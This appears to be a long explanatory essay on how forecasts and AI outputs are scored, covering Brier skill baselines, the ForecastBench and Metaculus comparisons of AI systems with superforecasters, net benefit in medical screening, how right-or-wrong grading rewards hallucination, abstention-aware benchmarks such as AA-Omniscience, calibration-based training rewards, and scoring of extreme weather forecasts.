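The forecaster who improved on the coin flips has the better average Brier score, because the rare events had so little error to remove. Paleka and colleagues go further, claiming that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. That claim is too strong, because telling those apart lowers the Brier score by only 0.01, while perfect foresight of events with a 5% chance lowers it by 0.0475. With equal numbers of each kind of event, the claim holds only when the rare events are rarer than about 1 in 100.

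Calculating skill separately for each kind of question and then averaging the results reverses the ranking, as the last column shows. Neither average is the correct one. An insurer who cares about the rare events would want the score for those events reported separately.

### Which alternative to beat

The size of a skill score depends as much on the baseline as on the system. Each common baseline tests something different and leaves out different information that someone would need when deciding whether to use the forecasts.

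| Baseline | What beating it shows | What a decision-maker still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The system can tell some cases apart | Whether anyone would otherwise have relied on the base rate |
| Persistence (no change from now) | The system foresees some changes | Whether it foresees the important ones early enough to act |
| Existing system | Switching would improve the forecasts | Whether better forecasts would change any decision, and repay the cost of switching |
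| Crowd forecast or market price | The system adds something to what the crowd knows | How it does on questions that no crowd has considered |
| Experts | The system did better than those experts on those questions | Whether the experts were working as they normally do |

The rain system can have almost no skill when measured against a persistence baseline, which forecasts tomorrow's weather from today's. Suppose half of all wet days are followed by another wet day. With a 10% base rate, rain then follows about 5.6% of dry days. A baseline that forecasts a 50% chance of rain after a wet day and 5.6% after a dry one has an expected Brier score of 0.072. Against this baseline, the rain system's skill is 0.03 instead of 0.22. A cruder baseline, which is certain that tomorrow will be like today, would score 0.10, which is worse than the 0.09 expected from always forecasting the base rate.

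The base rate is the easiest baseline to compute, and some studies use no other. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. On questions resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for the base rate, which is a skill of 0.11 to 0.15. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which is worse than the base rate. Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the outcomes of the questions, which nobody could have known in advance, so it was slightly harder to beat than one estimated beforehand. They call the Claude models' gain marginal in practice, but acknowledge that without market prices or expert forecasts they cannot tell how much better anyone could have done.

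Crowd forecasts are a harder baseline to beat, but a system can look like a good forecaster by finding and repeating them. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that ambitious benchmarks measure a system's edge over the crowd. The evaluator can then show the system the crowd's forecast, because repeating it gives no edge.

### How dividing can spoil a proper score

A skill score can be improper even when the score underneath is proper. Suppose the baseline forecast is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, a forecaster believes the chance is 30%, and the evaluator computes a skill score for that day alone. The baseline's squared error is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it does not. The skill score divides the forecaster's squared error by the baseline's, so the forecaster's squared error counts 81 times as much on a dry day as on a wet one. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected skill of −5.5,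 while a forecast of 0.5% has an expected skill of 0.63. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting almost no chance of rain.

Allan Murphy analysed this kind of hedging in 1973, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery repeated the warning in their 2007 review of proper scoring rules. The problem shrinks if the evaluator averages both scores over many independent questions before dividing, because no single outcome then changes the denominator much. Using a denominator fixed in advance eliminates the problem.

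Using the difference between the baseline's score and the system's avoids the problem. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, subtract the system's Brier score from the market price's. The system's forecast can't affect the market's score, so the difference is as proper as the Brier score itself, and a system that copies the price scores exactly zero. They calculate that detecting a true edge of 0.02 over the market, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 350 resolved questions, and that an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many. More would be needed if questions depended on the same event, such as an election.

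Paleka and colleagues suggest reporting market profits as further evidence of an edge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profits also depend on the timing and size of bets, so a trader with accurate probabilities can still lose money. Profits are closer to a benefit someone wants, but mostly for people who bet.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. It compares language models with superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, while the models keep answering new questions, so the two groups' raw Brier scores are not comparable.

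*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes the benchmark's updated design. Every two weeks the benchmark poses 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public data, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will step on Mars by 2030. The overall score is the plain average of the scores on the two halves. By August 2026, 521 of the superforecasters' dataset questions had resolved but only 57 of their market questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question in their overall score.

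The difficulty adjustment differs between the two halves. For a market question, the Institute subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.16 on questions where the market scored 0.20, and another scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.07. The second has the better raw score, but the adjusted scores are −0.04 and +0.01, so the first ranks higher. The market price is therefore the baseline, and the subtraction is the same as in Foresight Arena with the sign reversed.

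Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute fits a statistical model in which each error is the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and estimates all the numbers together. It can then compare two forecasters with no questions in common through others who answered some of the same questions as each. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters shared no questions, so they could be compared only in this way.

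The adjustment seems much better than the alternatives. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that in the Institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, against 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. But subtracting the market's error is neutral only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus analysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. The average forecaster therefore gets a better adjusted score on hard questions. The effect is much smaller for strong forecasters, and correcting for it hardly changed the superforecasters' result.

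### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the Institute changed how it presents these scores. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argued that few readers can make sense of a squared probability, and proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √(mean Brier score)) × 100.

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters' overall score of 0.086 converts to an index of 70.6, which is what a forecaster would get by saying 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that doesn't. It is not the percentage of questions the superforecasters got right.

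On a single question, the square root cancels the square, so the index equals (1 − |p − o|) × 100, where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 0 or 1. This score falls linearly as absolute error rises, so it rewards overstated confidence just as absolute error does.

The original post claimed that the index was strictly proper because it keeps Brier scores in the same order. Two readers objected, and Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim in an addendum dated 5 March. They explain that a proper score stays proper when it is multiplied by a constant and another constant is added, but not necessarily after a nonlinear transformation such as a square root. In their example, with only ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the forecast with the best expected index is very close to 70%. ForecastBench takes the root only after averaging hundreds of questions, so the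 remaining incentive to exaggerate should be small, though related questions weaken that argument somewhat. Taking the root does not change the order of the leaderboard.

The curve did change one headline result, the predicted date when the models would match superforecasters. A straight line through the models' Brier scores gave March 2027, and a straight line through the same results on the new index gave May 2027.

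The index can also change when the forecasts stay the same. To put adjusted scores back on a familiar scale, the Institute adds a constant, the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. Dominus calculates that this constant rose by 36.9% in four months as harder questions resolved, which lowered the superforecasters' market index from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August. Their forecasts still dated from 2024, and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173.

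| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall Brier score, adjusted (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Overall index | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| April 2026 | Market index | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| 11 August 2026 | Market index | 75.6 | 76.6 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much. The April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, which converts them back to Brier scores and concludes that the best AI system's error was about 50% larger. That percentage depends on the added constant, and with August's it would have been about 33% for the same gap in adjusted scores.

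The leading system in August, from a company called Cassi, combines several language models with a pipeline that searches for recent information. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, with p-values for a difference ranging from 0.14 to 0.41. Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none, and the Institute itself describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead.

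### What copying the price earns

On the main leaderboard, the prompt for each market question includes the market price from about ten days before forecasts were due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast was exactly the price in the prompt.

Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would have earned a market index of 70.9 on 11 August 2026. Superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher and Cassi 5.7 points higher, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored the same or lower. The Institute also runs its own simple models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still below the 70.9 they would have earned by copying the price.

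A stricter test compares forecasts with the newer price from the day they were due, which no participant saw in the prompt. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than this price, and none was significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were both significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers the uncorrected figures fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but is less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it had topped the same leaderboard.

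The superforecasters' results show how much a skill score depends on the baseline. On their 57 resolved market questions, they had a Brier score of 0.083. Their skill score is 0.67 against a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25, and 0.17 against the market price on the due date, which scored 0.100. They had also seen a price, and some of their written explanations refer to it.

None of this proves that a given system copies the market price. A forecaster who reasons well will often come close to that price, and outside teams do not publish their prompts. Copying is also fine in a tool for someone who would never have looked up the price. But that person could look it up for free, so the fair measure of what the system adds is how far it scores above 70.9, a baseline the leaderboard doesn't show.

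### Which humans, and which questions

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the Institute's July announcement, objects to the human forecasts used in the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound. The human forecasts are two years old, and the Institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's clients pay for teams that discuss and revise theirs. The benchmark may therefore understate what such teams can do. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide newer forecasts but not necessarily change how the superforecasters work.

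Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the gap in time by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other questions into a team forecast. It chose the bots this way so that luck on the 99 shared questions would not influence the choice.

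The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, where 0 means equal accuracy (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). A year earlier, the bots scored −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament the bot team scored −0.26 and only four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had led "by a large margin" in every tournament is out of date.

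The result depends on which humans are the baseline. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026. On ForecastBench, the median forecast of the general public ranked second in 2024 but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The comparison with the public is more useful to a manager who would otherwise have asked a colleague, while the comparison with superforecasters is more useful to a ministry that already employs professionals.

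A market baseline is also limited because markets exist only for questions that many people find interesting. A firm wondering whether a supplier will deliver on time has no price to look up. A system that does no better than markets could be very useful for such questions, or it could do as badly as the Institute's simple models did without a price. Those models had no access to news, so a better-equipped system would probably do better, but its score on market questions with the price provided does not measure how much better. Crowds may also be a weak baseline where the stakes are high. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

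A benchmark's questions may not be the ones that matter for a decision. ForecastBench has so far asked only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment says most of its clients need probabilities for several outcomes or for a range of values, along with the reasoning. Someone choosing a policy usually wants to know what will happen if they adopt it and if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

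## Scoring answers when errors have different costs

Many systems give users a yes or no instead of a probability. Software that screens patients, for example, usually either flags a patient or does not. A missed illness rarely does the same harm as a needless test. In an invented example, two tools screen the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 45 |
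| Misses | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 250 |
| Correct rejections | 850 | 700 |
| Precision | 29% | 15% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags. A tool that correctly flags a single patient has perfect precision even if it misses many others, because precision doesn't count missed patients. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a tool that flags everybody has perfect recall.

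F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the hits divided by the sum of patients flagged and patients ill. For tool A that is 80/190, or about 0.42. Giving precision and recall equal weight implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed illness. Flagging one more patient, whose risk is q, adds 2q on average to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. Someone tuning tool A for F1 would therefore flag patients with a risk above 21%, while someone tuning a tool with an F1 of 0.9 would flag only those above 45%. The risk that justifies a test probably shouldn't depend on how good the software is.

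Most tools compute a risk score and flag everyone above a cutoff. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of healthy patients flagged at each cutoff, and the area under it is the AUC, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. AUC doesn't require choosing a cutoff, which is convenient early in development, when nobody knows how doctors will use the tool. But it includes performance at cutoffs that no doctor would choose, and it doesn't change if every stated risk is divided by ten. Tools A and B could be the same program with two different cutoffs. They would then have the same AUC (about 0.88 if straight lines join the points), so it couldn't help a hospital choose between them.

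### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure in 2006 that brings the cost of errors into the score. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that they wanted something more informative about clinical value than discrimination and calibration, but less unwieldy than a full analysis of every consequence. The method asks at what risk of disease a doctor would act. If that risk is t, then

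net benefit = hits / patients − (false alarms / patients) × t/(1 − t).

As with the farmer's frost covers, the threshold t reflects how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss, here t/(1 − t). A doctor who acts at a threshold of 10% accepts nine needless interventions for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts a ninth as much as a hit. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* derives the same formula from one that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1884 while discussing Finley's tornado forecasts.

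| | Acting at 10% risk | Acting at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Tool B | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| Flag everyone | −0.056 | 0.031 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 |

Tool A has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 10%, and tool B does at 2%. The ranking changes because the two thresholds weigh false alarms differently against missed illnesses. A net benefit of 0.029 is equivalent to finding 29 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Tool B finds five more ill patients than tool A but raises 150 more false alarms, or 30 for each extra patient found, so it is better only at thresholds below 1 in 31, about 3.2%.

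One objection is that nobody knows t. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that the profit and loss in Peirce's formula are unknown in most applications. The usual solution is to plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which gives a decision curve. A hospital choosing between tools A and B then needs to know only whether its threshold is above 3.2%, which is much easier than determining the exact threshold.

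The range still needs a justification. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* looks mainly at thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. At 5%, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times as much. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses 5% to 20%, partly because typical bleeding rates are lower, at 0.8% to 3.5%. That is a weaker reason, since a low base rate doesn't make an intervention more burdensome. Closer observation is a small burden and might be worth it at a 3% risk, while a drug with side effects might not be worth it at 10%.

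The size of a tool's advantage also depends on the threshold. *Endometrioid Immunohistochemical Prognostic Score Integrating SIRT1, HMGB1, Bcl-2, and Caspase-3 Expression*, an exploratory study of endometrial cancer, compared a new score with existing clinical grouping. At a 5% threshold, the new score had a net benefit of 0.051, against 0.042 for the grouping. At 30%, the new score's advantage more than doubled, with a net benefit of 0.029 against 0.007.

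Net benefit weighs false alarms against missed cases in the same way for every patient, though a false alarm may be worse for a frail one. It also leaves out the cost of running the tool. And it changes with how common the condition is, so a result from a specialist clinic may not hold in general practice.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a sepsis warning model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model, made by the software company Epic, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, and 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis.

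Part of the trouble was that the headline score was lower at a new site, where the AUC was only 0.63. The model did worse at the working cutoff than either figure suggests. With an alarm at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of its alarms were right. It could help most with patients who did not get antibiotics promptly, and it caught 183 of those, or 7% of all the sepsis cases.

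By these counts, the risk of sepsis was about 12% in the stays the alarm flagged and 5.4% in those it didn't. Following the alarm could therefore have helped only doctors who would investigate at a risk somewhere between those two figures. Doctors with a lower threshold should investigate everybody, and those with a higher one should ignore the alarm. For the invented tool A, the equivalent range is about 1% to 29%.

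### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The same problem arises when a language model can reply "I don't know". A right answer corresponds to a hit and a wrong one to a false alarm, and how sure the model should be before answering depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that most benchmarks ignore this. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence.

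"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Declining to answer earns nothing, while an answer with any chance of being right earns something on average. Even a random guess at somebody's birthday is right one time in 365. So a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. Developers choose models and training methods by these scores, so models continue to guess.

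OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the preprint, gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two apply penalties to them.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
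| Score if an error costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. It scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 3 points, both models score below zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, the same factor as in net benefit. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. This is −0.6 at p = 0.6, 0 at p = 0.75 and +0.6 at p = 0.9, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when p is above 0.75.

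In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that an evaluator can equally give 1 point for a right answer, t points for declining and nothing for an error. The incentives are identical, and an instruction such as "abstaining earns 75% credit" is easier to understand. They call a question that includes its scoring rules an open rubric.

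The *Nature* paper also shows how measuring only accuracy can lead a team to reject a safeguard against errors. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) each answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. This check reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, because it sometimes discarded a correct answer.

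### Objections and replies

The mathematics of the guessing incentive is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much hallucination the incentive explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes but don't separate them empirically. One is that the model lacks the fact, and the other is that graders reward it for not abstaining. The paper's design compares questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs. Developers could also penalise wrong answers in training without waiting for leaderboards to change, so public benchmarks can't be entirely to blame.

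Models may also not respond to a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical exam questions under five penalty conditions. No model ever abstained, though their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 25 points, a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages −0.56 points a question, so even the best model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8% when the penalty for an error was 100 points. With that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%, but GPT-4o still answered about four in five questions.

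Those are older models, and Kalai and colleagues reasonably reply that changing the score would give developers a reason to train models that adjust to the penalty, since a model that doesn't adjust will rank low. They also report that GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer on ordinary SimpleQA, became more accurate than o4-mini when the questions stated the scoring, which suggests that some newer models do adjust.

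People asking real questions seldom state a threshold, however, so an open rubric may reveal little about how a product behaves by default. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that search a collection of documents before answering, and it shows them the question but not the scoring rule. It deducts 4 points for each error, which makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider hidden penalties unfair, since no imperfect model can be best at every threshold if it has to guess which one applies. That objection matters less to a company choosing a product for its staff than it does in a contest between developers, because the staff won't state a threshold either.

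Penalties also magnify grading mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer that fails an exact match may be valid but missing from the reference list. That mistake lowers the model's score by 1 point under ordinary grading, but by 4 points when wrong answers carry a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. A date that is off by a day counts the same as one off by a century, and a biography can contain one falsehood or ten.

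OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. On this view, the problem will not disappear as accuracy rises, though some people expect it to.

### Benchmarks that subtract wrong answers

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with few incorrect ones, yet accuracy became the benchmark's headline figure. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, calculates its main score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This score suits someone who wants a model to answer only when it is at least 50% confident.

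At its launch in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, the company replaced the original 6,000 questions with a harder set of 3,000, so old and new scores are not comparable.

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score and Claude Fable 5.1 first by accuracy. The other figures here are approximate because they are derived from the page's rounded scores.

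| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Net score (an error costs 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers and is the better choice for someone whose confidence threshold is below about 35%. For someone who needs 75% confidence, it is barely better than having no model, unless telling it the stakes would make it decline more often.

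Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so Carbon's rate is 11% although only 5% of its responses were wrong. A low rate does not imply a useful model, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the page for the older question set, showed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which was not among the leaders on accuracy or net score.

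Because of this denominator, a model can lose points on the company's combined score by answering more questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4 index points from the two together. Suppose it also gave right answers to the 10% of questions that it declined or only partly answered. Its accuracy would rise to 78%, but all its remaining answers would be wrong, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%. It would then earn only 7.8 points. The net score doesn't have this problem, because a right answer always raises it.

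### Training models to state their confidence

A benchmark penalty affects a model only if someone trains the model to avoid it. Training on factual or mathematical questions usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which favours guessing for the reason Kalai and colleagues give. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier term from the reward, so that a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

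A model gains nothing under this reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, even though those answers would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (p − q)². The second term is zero when the model states its true confidence, leaving p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.64, while stating 100% gives 0.60. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gives 0.

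The log score would not work as well here. An answer with an even chance of being right, stated with honest confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, below the zero for a deliberately wrong one. The same holds whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the model that Damani and colleagues trained in this way was right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Its expected calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. A model that always claimed certainty and was right 63% of the time would also have an error of 0.37. Calibration improved on datasets outside the training too, though by less. Users need discrimination to decide which answers to check, and neither accuracy nor calibration error measures it.

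*Honesty over Accuracy* puts the penalty for wrong answers into the training reward instead, so that the model learns when to decline. This gives the model one fixed threshold for answering, which is convenient if all its users face similar stakes. If the model states its confidence, each user can choose their own threshold, but this only helps users who read the stated confidence and know how serious a mistake would be for them.

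## AI weather forecasts and the scoring of extreme events

Three studies since 2024 compared largely the same models on extreme weather and disagreed about whether AI or physics-based models did better, even though weather forecasts are specific and can be checked within days. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the forecasts.

A physics-based weather model solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid covering the Earth. The usual benchmark for AI models is HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Developers typically trained them to minimise squared or absolute error.

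### How squared error smooths a storm

Suppose a storm of strength 20 will hit one of two towns, with equal chance, and the other town will have a strength of 0. A forecaster who picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if right and 800 if wrong, since the forecast is then off by 20 in both towns. The expected total is 400. A forecaster who predicts 10 for both towns is off by 10 in each, for a total of 200. The second forecast has half the expected squared error, but it describes weather that cannot happen and never warns either town of the storm.

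If the possible outcomes have an average of m, the expected squared error of a forecast x is (x − m)² plus the variance of the outcomes, so forecasting the average always minimizes it. The smoothing grows with uncertainty. If the first town had a 90% chance of the storm, the best forecast would be 18 for that town and 2 for the other, which still looks like a storm. Several days ahead, when the storm could be anywhere in a region, the average is nearly the same everywhere in it.

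Picking the wrong town gives a total of 800 because of the double penalty. The forecast is penalized once for the storm it wrongly predicted and again for the one it missed, while a forecast of calm in both towns totals only 400. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, note that this encourages models to blur their forecasts and drop small, intense events. But if the towns are 20 km apart, a regional rescue service would much rather have a forecast that misplaces the storm than one that predicts calm.

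In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models from 30 start dates and found that all those trained on squared error lost fine detail. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers improved GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km by changing only its loss function, the score that training minimises.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that HRES and a model trained on squared error are not directly comparable, because HRES forecasts one possible day's weather, while the model forecasts the average of many possibilities.

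### Scoring only the extremes

Extreme weather is rare, so it hardly affects an average score over all days. An evaluator who cares about storms might therefore score only the places where a storm struck. In the two-town example, the forecaster who picks a town would then have an expected squared error of 200, the one who forecasts 10 for both towns would have 100, and one who forecasts 20 for both would have 0. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues 2017 paper called this problem the forecaster's dilemma, because the best strategy when evaluators look only at cases in which an extreme occurred is to always forecast extremes.

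The outcome-weighted squared error is a score of this kind. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a threshold t, such as the local heat record, it is

the sum of (x − y)² over cases with y > t, divided by the number of those cases.

The best forecast under this score is the average of the outcomes above the threshold, however unlikely those outcomes are. The score does not penalize false alarms, because the evaluator never looks at them.

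In 2022 Robert Taggart proposed a threshold-weighted squared error, which includes every case. It splits the squared error into parts for values below and above the threshold, and keeps only the part above. If x and y now stand for distances above the threshold (negative if below), the penalties are as follows.

| | Charge | Example with a record of 40 °C | Charge in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
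| Hit | (x − y)² | Forecast 43, outcome 42 | 1 |
| Miss | y² | Forecast 38, outcome 42 | 4 |
| False alarm | x² − 2xy | Forecast 42, outcome 38 | 12 |
| Correct rejection | 0 | Forecast 38, outcome 36 | 0 |

The miss and the false alarm in the table are both off by four degrees, so each has an ordinary squared error of 16, but the false alarm's penalty is three times as large. This ratio holds whenever the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of the threshold and equally far from it. If that distance is a, the penalty is a² for the miss and a² + 2a² = 3a² for the false alarm.

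In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this ratio and suggest that it arises because the score must still favour the average as the best forecast. They warn against reading it as an economic cost. A forecaster choosing between 38 °C and 42 °C would score better by saying 42 only if its chance were above 75%, and few emergency planners would wait for that much certainty. The penalty for a miss also doesn't depend on how far off the forecast was. When the outcome is 42 °C, forecasts of 39 °C and 20 °C both receive a penalty of 4.

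### The continuous ranked probability score

The dilemma is easier to avoid if the forecast gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "at most z", added up over every z. It is a proper score, lower is better, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

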